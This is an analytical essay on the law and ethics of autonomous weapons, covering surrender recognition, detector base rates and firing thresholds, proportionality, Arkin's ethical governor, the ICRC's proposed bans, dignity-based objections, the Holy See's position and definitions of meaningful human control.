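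Surrender is hard to recognise because there is no single agreed way to do it. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to lay down his rifle can look very like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards enemy lines for medical help, which looks like an advance. Any of these people may have been a lawful target a few seconds earlier. Human Rights Watch argues more generally, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues to human intentions.

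Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The ICRC interprets this as requiring attackers to assess whether the indications are strong enough, in the particular circumstances, to warrant an attack. Engineers could treat a low score for "combatant" as doubt, but a model can give a high score even when it is wrong, so the presumption might not protect civilians whom the model misidentifies.

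The ICRC says that only humans can reliably assess context, but it cites no tests of this claim, and soldiers misread gestures too. A future weapon could also use more context than a single image, such as a recording of the previous ten minutes. But training a model to recognise surrender would require many correctly labelled examples of real surrenders, and the people labelling them would often have to guess what someone intended. Enemies also adapt, so if raised hands stop the weapon, some fighters will raise their hands and then attack. Sharkey (2019) points out that an enemy might also trick a robot into a wrongful killing.

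### A detector that is right 98% of the time

Suppose for now that everyone's status is fixed and a detector is good at recognising it. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 are combatants, and the detector flags 95% of them and 2% of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |

The detector classifies about 98% of the people correctly, but about 20 of the roughly 39 people it flags are civilians. A weapon that attacked everyone it flagged would therefore kill slightly more civilians than combatants. This happens because civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so the detector flags many civilians even if it misclassifies only a small percentage of them.

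On a test range where 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, the same detector would flag 475 combatants and 10 civilians. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 98% of the people the detector flagged were combatants. To reach even 90% in the district, the detector could flag only about 2 of the 980 civilians. That is an error rate of roughly 0.2%, a tenth of the original rate.

An officer therefore can't judge how likely a flagged person is to be a combatant without knowing roughly how many combatants there are among the civilians. In a city, that number may be what she is trying to find out. The figures also assume that the detector scans each person once. A drone that circles for hours scans the same people repeatedly, and unless its errors always involve the same people, it will flag more and more civilians at least once.

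The example shows that 98% accuracy is a poor guide to how many civilians a weapon will kill. It isn't a reason to prefer people, because a human sentry who mistook 2% of civilians for combatants would do just as badly.

### The value judgement inside a threshold

A more careful weapon would attack only when the estimated probability that the target is a combatant is above a threshold, and whoever sets that threshold has to decide how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a combatant go.

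Suppose the people who configure the weapon score wrongly killing a civilian as nine times as bad as failing to attack a combatant, and score correct decisions as zero. If the probability that the person is a combatant is *p*, attacking has an expected badness of 9 × (1 − *p*), and holding fire has an expected badness of *p*. Attacking is less bad when *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.9. In general, a ratio of *r* to 1 gives a threshold of *r* / (*r* + 1). The threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad, and 0.99 if killing a civilian is 99 times as bad.

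People choose the ratio of nine; no sensor can measure it. An engineer who enters 0.9 because it seems a sensible default has also chosen it, perhaps without noticing. At exactly 0.9, the rule allows one civilian death for every nine combatant deaths. Setting that threshold seems to be a policy decision that a minister should have to defend in public.

A fixed ratio is also a poor substitute for judgement because the harm from sparing a combatant varies. Sparing a gunner who is about to fire on a clinic may do far more harm than sparing a sleeping cook. A high probability doesn't remove the duty to take precautions either. If another minute of observation would establish whether the person is a combatant, at no risk, attacking at 0.91 would be wrong even if that is above the threshold.

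The threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten people scored at 0.9 are combatants. Software that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. On the range where half the people are combatants, a score of 0.9 means that the sensor reading is nine times as common among combatants as among civilians. In the district, where there is one combatant for every 49 civilians, the same reading gives odds of 9 to 49 that the person is a combatant, or a probability of about 16%. Unless someone corrects for the difference, the weapon will attack people its software scores at 0.9, and about five in six of them will be civilians.

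### Comparing deaths with military advantage

Proportionality raises a different problem, because the attacker may know who the civilians are. Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an armoured column by a day and probably kill four people living beside it. A day's delay and four deaths have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other.

The value of the delay also depends on the rest of the war. The same bridge may matter a great deal just before an offensive and hardly at all a week later. The ICRC notes that the advantage must be concrete and direct, which excludes speculative benefits. States disagree about how much they may count. Some assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, so that destroying one radar counts towards disabling an entire air-defence system. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong to a single coordinated attack, but otherwise each strike has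 to be justified separately. A weapon's software would therefore need information about the strike's purpose as well as its target.

Civilian harm is easier to count, but it includes more than the harm from the blast itself. The ICRC counts all indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, however distant or delayed. If a strike on a power station stops the pumps that supply a hospital with water and patients die as a result, their deaths may count too.

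People compare things that have no common unit, as when courts award money for a lost leg. The people who decide set the exchange rate, and measuring the leg more precisely would not reveal it. Once someone has supplied a rate, a program can apply it consistently, perhaps more consistently than a tired officer.

In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the "reasonable commander" standard. International courts do not expect commanders to find a single correct rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced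 combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to the two, and that even commanders would not always agree in close cases.

The reasonable commander standard allows software whose recommendations fall within the range that reasonable commanders would accept. But such software would be hard to produce by training a model on past decisions. Armies keep most of those decisions secret, and the model would learn what commanders usually did, which may differ from what a reasonable commander would have done. The standard also applies to the officer who launches the weapon. She must have good grounds for relying on the software, even if its answer later turns out to be acceptable.

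Before a planned strike, military analysts may estimate civilian deaths from the weapon's effects, the type of building and the number of people likely to be inside at that hour. The reported limit of 30 expected deaths during the invasion of Iraq determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. An attack expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one supply lorry would be plainly excessive, while one expected to kill 31 might be lawful if it stopped a massacre. Software could take over these estimates and might make them better, but letting it replace the official who reads the estimate and decides whether to approve the strike would be a much bigger step.

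The commander of an autonomous weapon must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in advance, so the ICRC holds that every possible strike has to be proportionate, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander may be able to assess this for a weapon that targets warships in the open sea, but in a city there are too many possibilities for anyone to assess.

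### How Arkin's ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology made the best-known attempt to put distinction and proportionality into software. He called his program an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running at a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It can block the attack or change how the robot conducts it.

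Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype on a simulated armed drone. Humans had to authorise lethal force and accept responsibility beforehand. The governor then worked as follows:

1. It converted sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". One statement concerned whether the drone had identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
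2. It compared the statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and others from the rules of engagement for that mission. If any prohibition applied, it blocked the attack and reported the reason. The design reclassifies a surrendered or wounded target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner.
3. It checked whether the rules of engagement required an attack. If they didn't, the drone held fire, even if no prohibition applied.
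4. It searched the available ways of attacking for one that would hit the target with the least other harm.
5. It looked up in a table whether the remaining harm was acceptable. The table had five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage, from none to high. At the lowest level of necessity, only attacks without collateral damage could go ahead. At the highest, even high collateral damage was permissible.

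In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks covered the cemetery. That prohibition would not have applied to the same funeral in an open field. The presence of a priest or a grieving mother was not a reason for blocking the attack, though most people would think of that first.

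In a second simulation, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected an attack that would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allowed this as limited collateral damage for a target of that importance.

The fourth step resembles the legal duty to take precautions, and it suits a computer well because it involves searching many options for the least harmful one. The fifth step relies on weighing that was done earlier, when someone filled in the table. Arkin's team described the table's values as purely hypothetical. The highest level has no upper limit, so a strike that killed 50 civilians and one that killed 5,000 could both count as "high" and go ahead. Under the law, no target is important enough to justify an unlimited number of civilian deaths.

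A governor of this kind has an advantage over a learned target profile because a lawyer can read its rules and it gives a reason whenever it blocks an attack. But it can only apply its rules to the statements that the first step produces. If the perception model classifies a surrendering soldier as an attacker, no prohibition applies and the governor permits the attack. Arkin's team acknowledged that they were assuming accurate target discrimination, which the ICRC considers a nearly insoluble problem for human targets.

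### Would robots behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. His best argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether an approaching man is armed may be killed, but an army can let a robot wait and risk losing it.

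Robots have no fear or anger, and they need not share the human tendency to fit new information into a story they already believe. That tendency may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin adds that robots could use more kinds of sensors and combine information faster. They might also report crimes by soldiers serving alongside them, and their presence might discourage such crimes.

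Arkin uses a 2006 report on troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office to show how poorly soldiers behave. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

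These answers are disturbing, but they don't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully. The 10% figure combines damaging property with hitting people, and much of the rest concerns attitudes. The troops were also patrolling streets and searching houses, which today's autonomous weapons don't do. A fair comparison would put soldiers and an autonomous weapon in the same situations, with the same information, and count the wrongful attacks by each, but Arkin cites no such test.

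Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, recklessness, ethnic cleansing and the wish to punish a population. He says that this kind of thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. Its absence would help prevent killings caused by revenge and recklessness, which often arise in the soldiers themselves. But ethnic cleansing and collective punishment are frequently policies, and a robot can carry them out without feeling hatred, whereas a human soldier can refuse. Arkin's governor would block such orders only if the army left its prohibitions switched on.

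Human reluctance to kill may save more lives than Arkin's comparison suggests. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of the 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have challenged the 15% figure. If it is even roughly right, replacing soldiers with robots would remove this reluctance as well as the rage.

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), the roboticist Noel Sharkey objects mainly that autonomous weapons can't tell combatants from non-combatants and can't ensure that an attack's military advantage outweighs the civilian casualties. He describes them as "not bright enough to be called stupid". In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), Sharkey presents military robots as the latest in a long series of inventions, from stones and bows to aircraft, that let people kill from ever further away. Arkin shares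 part of this worry, writing that distance lets people avoid thinking about the humans they kill. He takes this as a reason to build restraints into the technology.

Much of their disagreement arises because Arkin compares real soldiers with robots that he hopes someone will build, while Sharkey's objections concern what robots could do at the time. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and says it is too early to know whether his project will succeed. Perception models have improved enormously since then, so Sharkey's description is now less accurate for recognising tanks, but it still fits quite well for judging what a man with a crate of rifles intends.

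Arkin's point about patience also depends on how armies use the weapons. A robot can wait for more information, but its owners may set a low threshold for firing because they want results, or because jamming has cut the link and the battery is running out. Building a robot without fear doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't prevent mistakes in identifying targets. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew fired and killed both airmen.

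Governments have taken up Arkin's argument. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia claimed that autonomous weapons can be more effective than human operators and reduce the risk of unintended strikes on civilians. It called their greater effectiveness "common knowledge" and gave no data. Russia also claimed that the weapons can reduce harm resulting from an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Such attitudes include hatred of another religion, but also the conviction that makes an operator refuse to shell a village.

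Russia repeated in September 2026 that it saw major humanitarian advantages in these weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. Two months earlier, a Russian drone had hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One disputed strike cannot refute a claim about what the weapons could do if used carefully. But a state that wants others to accept the claim could publish its weapons' error rates, and Russia has said it sees no obligation to publish even the results of its legal reviews.

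### Why the Red Cross wants two new rules

The ICRC holds that an officer must judge every possible strike in advance. She can do this only if the targets are unlikely to change their legal status between launch and impact. It therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

The first rule, as the ICRC worded it in August 2026, would ban developing or using any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC cites the mine ban and the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently as precedents for protecting people more strongly than objects. The laser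 ban did not stop armies from developing lasers for use against equipment.

The main reason for the rule is that a person can become protected within seconds, and no general profile covers all the ways this happens. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A single drone's failure to recognise a surrender may be a mistake, but an army that sends a thousand drones with no ability to recognise surrender against a trench will probably kill everyone in it.

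Shells can't recognise surrender either, as a defender of the weapons could point out. But a gunner aims at a position and may kill people who are surrendering there, whereas the drone would pick out each of them individually, possibly after they had put their hands up.

The second rule rests on a similar argument about objects. The law allows attacks on objects that are military by nature and on objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples of the second kind are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel where troops are staying temporarily. These become civilian objects again when circumstances change. They are also harder to recognise, because a weapon that looks for utility trucks an army has taken over may find the same kind of truck full of fleeing families.

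Tanks and warships are better targets for autonomous weapons, but they still pose problems. A tank's crew may be trying to surrender, and the weapon will still classify their vehicle as a tank. An army may be forbidden to attack a tank parked beside a school, even though the tank is a lawful target, because the attack would kill too many children. The ICRC claims only that the risk is lower with such targets, and it would add further limits, such as requiring that no civilians or civilian objects be present.

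Under the combined rules, armies fighting each other with tanks and warships could keep using autonomous weapons in many situations, but an army fighting insurgents who travel in ordinary pickup trucks could hardly use them at all. The rules would be most restrictive in wars where combatants are hardest to tell from civilians and where civilians tend to outnumber them most, though military planners may consider this a serious defect.

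A report that the ICRC reproduces in its casebook mentions strong expert arguments for regulating intent or use instead of the technology. This is a better objection to the first rule than to the second, which mostly concerns use. If engineers build a weapon that recognises surrender more reliably than soldiers do, a ban would lead to the deaths of some people it was meant to protect. The ICRC would accept that risk, partly because bans work best before a weapon spreads and partly because of who else would acquire it. In its August paper, the ICRC warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people. These buyers might have little interest in paying for a version that recognises surrender.

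## Whether killing by machine violates human dignity

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people mainly because a lawful target may become a protected person within seconds. That reason does not apply to an armed, unhurt soldier who is not surrendering and whom the weapon identifies correctly. An infantryman could lawfully shoot him, but many opponents of autonomous weapons think that killing him by machine would still violate his human dignity.

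Dignity in this sense is a worth that people have simply as people, and it limits what others may do to them even for a good purpose. An act can violate someone's dignity without leaving him worse off. If a court convicts a guilty thief without hearing him, he gets the sentence he would have received anyway, but he can still complain about how the court treated him. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that legal systems around the world avoid trials in the defendant's absence. He also noted that people let machines make line calls in sport but not value judgements with far-reaching consequences, such as court verdicts.

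*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a paper subtitled "Put Human Dignity First", lists several objections besides dignity, including arms races and malfunctions that cascade at machine speed. Diplomats and engineers might resolve those, but improving the weapons would not resolve the objection about dignity. Heyns therefore asks readers to assume that the weapons could comply with IHL and would save lives on average. He argues that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

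### Consideration, data and mercy

People who appeal to dignity make at least three different complaints. One is that nobody considered the person before killing him. Heyns wants a human being to decide whether to use lethal force and to confront the loss of each life in making that decision. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, turns this into a legal duty. According to the abstract in Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, nobody may delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force on its own. Asaro argues that killing someone without a human decision is arbitrary and therefore violates the right to life, even in war.

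In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) bases this complaint on Thomas Nagel's argument, made during the Vietnam War, that we have a personal relation even to an enemy, so whatever we do to him must be aimed at him as a person. Sparrow thinks this relation is missing when a machine picks the target, because nobody has decided that this particular man should die.

Another objection, made by Human Rights Watch, is that the algorithms "reduce people to data points" and so dehumanise them. For example, the weapon detects a soldier only as a warm shape holding a long object, and kills him because that shape matches a target profile. Heyns takes up Sparrow's comparison of the victims to vermin, which brings to mind "some kind of mechanized pesticide".

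The remaining complaint is that no one present could have shown *mercy*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons "merciless" in his speech to the November 2026 conference, as reported in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. George Orwell described a clear case of mercy from the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to snipe at Franco's trenches when a half-dressed soldier ran into view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, so Orwell had no duty to spare him. Heyns values soldiers' capacity for this kind of grace and fears that machines built to meet a minimum standard would never exceed it.

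### Shells, mines and missiles

Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among the critics of the dignity argument. He objects that artillery, mines and cruise missiles also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. If killing without considering each victim violates dignity, armies routinely violated it with ordinary weapons throughout the last century.

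Heyns can accept part of this. He thinks machines' lack of morality and mortality was among the reasons for banning landmines. He also worries about losing a moment of deliberation only "in those cases where it may be feasible". That limit would excuse an artillery battery firing at an enemy it can't see, but it might also excuse an autonomous weapon whose radio link the enemy has jammed, which is when armies most want such a weapon.

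It is also unclear how much consideration dignity requires. If an officer must think about each person he kills, shelling a trench is wrong. If he only has to accept in general that people there will die, he can also launch an autonomous weapon at the trench.

A drone that targets a particular face makes the difficulty worse. If intelligence officers study an enemy general for months, decide to kill him, and send a drone that can attack only someone with his face, they have considered him more thoroughly than soldiers consider almost any enemy. By this standard, killing him with the drone shows him more respect than killing him with a shell would, yet many people would find the drone more sinister. If the drone instead attacks anyone whose face its model classifies as a fighter's, nobody has considered the victim, but nobody considers a shell's victim either.

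The complaint about data does explain why the drone seems worse. The drone measures the man and kills him because of the measurements, whereas the shell uses no information about the man it kills. Singling someone out on weak grounds can be more insulting than leaving his fate to chance. An applicant who loses a job in a lottery has less to resent than one rejected for her postcode. The same complaint applies to a mine, which selects its victim by weight.

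But turning a person into data can't be wrong in itself, because a hospital scanner does it too. A sniper may also know nothing about his target except the uniform, and the law lets him shoot. Unlike the drone, he can respond to something besides the uniform, such as a man clutching his trousers. The drone therefore differs from the shell because it turns people into data, but it differs from the sniper only because it can't show mercy.

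| How an enemy soldier dies | Did anyone consider him? | Did a measurement of him select him? | Could anyone have spared him at the last moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sniper watches him and fires | Yes | No | Yes |
| A careless conscript fires at a movement | No | No | Yes |
| A shell lands in his trench | No | No | No |
| A cruise missile hits his barracks | No | No | No |
| He steps on a mine | No | Yes | No |
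| A drone attacks him because he matches a profile of soldiers | No | Yes | No |
| A drone finds him by his face after officers chose him by name | Yes | Only to find him | No |

Only the mine and the drone that carries a profile of soldiers are open to all three complaints. Lack of consideration and lack of mercy are common in modern war. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons but not to artillery therefore has to argue that it is wrong to single out a person by measurement when nobody can respond to anything else about them.

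That objection doesn't apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and it applies only weakly to a weapon that destroys a tank with its crew inside. It covers roughly the weapons that the Red Cross wants to ban, and anti-personnel mines, which most states have already renounced. Although the general would probably feel just as hunted, the objection may not cover the drone sent after him.

### A careless conscript and a careful machine

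A nineteen-year-old conscript clearing a street fires without thinking at movement in a window and kills an enemy rifleman. In the next street, an autonomous weapon monitors a similar window for ten minutes, detects that the man there is armed and alone in the room, and kills him. Both victims are lawful targets, and neither killing harms a civilian.

Nobody considered either man. We can prefer the conscript only if it matters that he could have considered his victim, even though he didn't. It is hard to see what the dead man gains from that. A defendant whose judge slept through the trial has at least as much to complain about as one convicted by a computer, and perhaps more, because the judge owed him attention and could have given it.

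A machine can't hold anyone in contempt, so if the second killing shows disrespect, the disrespect must come from the people who sent the weapon, and their reasons matter a good deal. A commander who chose the machine to spare the families in the building has hardly treated anyone as vermin, but one who chose it because it clears a street more cheaply comes closer to doing so.

The argument also assumes that the machine is less than a person. The strongest definition of autonomy that Sparrow mentions requires an autonomous weapon to be a moral agent with free will. Such a machine could consider its victim and might pity him, so the objections about consideration and mercy would be much weaker. No current weapon comes close to meeting this definition.

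Unlike the machine, the conscript could also have shown mercy. Engineers could imitate this, for example by making the machine spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The people it targets might then survive as often as they would against human soldiers, but nobody would call this mercy, because the machine would not be sparing anyone for a reason. So people who value mercy want more than a better chance of survival.

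Mercy is by definition more than a lawful target can demand, so it is odd to say that a weapon violates his dignity by killing him without it. Heyns makes a different point, that with machines that never do better than the minimum "we may risk giving up on hope for a better world". That is a reason to worry about the future of war, whether or not the individual victim was wronged.

Consideration matters more in policing. Police officers may kill only as a last resort, because of the danger a particular person poses at that moment, so they owe that person individual attention in a way that a gunner does not. Heyns made his strongest statement about policing. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post that questions the dignity argument, he called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

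### When killing becomes a routine

The objections so far concern the victim. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, and that two other effects make this worse. *Authorisation* leads people to stop judging an act for themselves once someone in authority has approved it. *Routinisation* breaks the act into small repeated tasks that no longer feel like killing. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman used the same three concepts in the 1970s to explain how ordinary people come to take part in massacres.

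In an army with autonomous weapons, one person might label images, another might update the profile, and an officer might release forty drones in one morning. All of them would be following an approved procedure, and none would have to look at anyone who dies. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons amplify all three effects and so erode moral constraints on killing. They also think the case for these weapons as a more humane way to fight is too often abstract and idealised.

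Their argument explains why it could be wrong to kill a thousand lawful targets in this way even if no single death seemed an insult to the victim's dignity. But bomber crews and artillery batteries also turned killing into a routine, so the argument applies to industrial warfare generally. To find out whether autonomous weapons make things worse, researchers would have to compare the conduct of units that use them with that of units that don't, and allow for the possibility that soldiers who never have to shoot anyone might come home less brutalised.

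The argument applies almost as strongly to decision-support software. An officer who approves a list of names, spending a few seconds on each, can still spare any of them, but the routine discourages it.

### The Holy See's position

The Holy See, the governing authority of the Catholic Church, made the dignity argument to the CCW's review conference in a position paper dated 19 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Pope Leo XIV had called for AI to be "disarmed" and urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban, according to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (2026).

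The paper's central claim is that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) reports that the Holy See also objects that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", partly by "reducing victims to data", and that outsourcing lethal decisions separates those who decide from the human consequences. These objections combine the complaint about data with the complaint about consideration. They don't depend on the Catholic belief that God made people in his image, though that belief is why the Church is so sure that every person has dignity.

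The Holy See regards obedience to international humanitarian law as indispensable but not sufficient, according to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish-language summary by Vatican News. Even if a weapon complied with every rule, it could still be an open question whether anyone may delegate lethal force to it. The paper appeals to the *Martens clause*, a provision dating from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. The clause gives the dignity argument a legal basis, but not a very secure one, because lawyers disagree about whether it can prohibit a weapon by itself and governments disagree about what the public conscience requires.

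The Holy See asked for a binding treaty and, until then, a moratorium on developing and using these weapons. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its further demand for a ban on those that target people "or whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". The ban on targeting people follows from the dignity argument, but the clause on accidental casualties is much stricter than existing law, which allows some incidental civilian deaths. Read literally, that clause could rule out a munition that attacks a radar if anyone lives nearby.

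The Holy See also argues from consequences. In February 2026, its representative Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva, that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear. He said this dangerously lowers the threshold for conflict (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development*, 2026). The November paper adds that peacekeeping and rebuilding depend on how the two sides fought. People may plausibly find it harder to make peace with an enemy who sent machines to kill their relatives.

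Heyns makes a similar argument about the two world wars. He thinks world leaders founded the United Nations partly because they had personally made the central military decisions and felt the consequences, and he connects this with the nearly 70 years without a global war that followed. But nuclear deterrence is an obvious alternative explanation for the absence of such a war.

### Respect and survival

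A civilian who could choose between a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from machines and a 2 in 1,000 risk from human soldiers would probably choose the machines. That would show only that she cares more about staying alive than about her dignity, which killing by machine could still violate. An enemy soldier might choose differently, because human soldiers miss, hesitate and occasionally take pity, so he may have better odds against them than against more accurate machines. The appeal to survival therefore answers the dignity argument better for civilians than for lawful targets, with whom the argument began.

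Suppose an army could retake a town from 100 enemy soldiers with either human troops or autonomous weapons. The troops would kill 95 of the soldiers, spare 5 out of compassion, and kill 10 civilians by mistake. The autonomous weapons would kill all 100 soldiers and 2 civilians. Using the weapons would therefore spare 8 more civilians, who had a right to their lives, but kill 5 more soldiers, who could only hope for mercy. To prefer the human troops, we would have to think that how 100 lawful targets die matters more than the lives of those 8 civilians.

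Heyns says that if killing by machine is inherently wrong, no other consideration could justify using autonomous weapons. He would then have to reject them even if, to use invented figures, they would save 80 or 800 civilians. That is very hard to accept, since civilians have dignity too, and their deaths are presumably a greater affront to it than a soldier's lawful death by algorithm. It is more plausible to treat the insult to dignity as a real harm that saving enough lives can outweigh.

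Kahn (2022) calls the view that respect for dignity requires a ban "Prohibitionism" and attributes it to Asaro. He grants that it starts from intuitive premises and leads to a clear policy, but looks for an alternative. If the insult to dignity is a harm to be weighed against benefits, one alternative is to restrict the weapons most tightly where they target people and save few lives, and less tightly where they destroy equipment.

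The attacking army's own soldiers also have a claim to protection. A government that sent conscripts into a dangerous town so that humans, not machines, would kill its enemies would have to justify that decision to the conscripts' parents. Heyns replies that the phrase "riskless war" leaves out the risk to everyone on the other side. The weapons shift the risk to enemy combatants and civilians, and an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack the civilians of the state that sent the machines.

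An autonomous weapon is rarely the only alternative to a conscript with a rifle. A remotely piloted drone also keeps soldiers out of danger, and its pilot can watch the target and decide not to fire. Concern for soldiers justifies removing the pilot only where remote control would fail, for instance under heavy jamming, or would endanger the pilots themselves.

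## What human control over a weapon requires

A drone pilot who watches a target on camera and can hold fire clearly controls the weapon. Armies want autonomous weapons partly to do without such a pilot. Proposals to regulate these weapons would therefore require a kind of control that people can still have once the weapon has begun to select targets, which campaigners call *meaningful human control*.

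### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013 the group urged the British government to insist on such control over individual attacks. It argued from two cases that it expected almost everyone to reject. In the first, a machine applies force without any human control. In the second, which the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, with no real awareness of what is happening.

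Human Rights Watch (2025), a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, took up the phrase, but several military powers resisted it. In 2019 the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed every reference to human control in the Geneva group's report and accepted only "consideration of the human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*. The opposition had weakened by November 2024. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists human control and judgement as "essential" among the formulations in that month's draft, and later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

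It wasn't clear what states had agreed to. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked them whether people always need direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether they can exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts selecting. In March 2026 the American delegation again rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), it argued that existing law does not require human control, and that this stricter standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Care differs from control because an officer can take great care over a launch and have no influence on the weapon afterwards.

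"Meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, while "context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary. Some variation is sensible, since a ship's gun in mid-ocean needs less supervision than a drone above a market. But the newer phrase leaves open who decides what a context requires. Campaigners noticed the change, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September 2026 whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

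### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known account of what "meaningful human control" could mean. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems made up of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions for control.

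The first condition, which they call *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack military trucks on a certain road, and a school bus pulls up beside one of them. She would want the drone to hold fire, and doing so would meet the condition in this respect. If the drone fires, it fails the condition, even though she chose the road, the hours and the target profile.

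The second condition is *tracing*. What the system does must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it, and who understands what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the drone's perception model relies on mud to recognise tanks, but not where the army will use it. The officer knows that every tractor in the valley is muddy, but not how the model works. Together they know enough to foresee that the drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, but neither does alone, so the condition probably fails.

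A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control even when nobody is able to intervene, provided that it responds to the right reasons and that somebody properly understood it. A person who presses the button to fire may still have no meaningful control. Tracking doesn't require a sophisticated machine. A ship's gun far out at sea can meet the condition fairly well because its crew would have almost no reason there not to shoot down an approaching missile. An army can meet it either by building a weapon that responds to more reasons or by using a simple one where few reasons arise.

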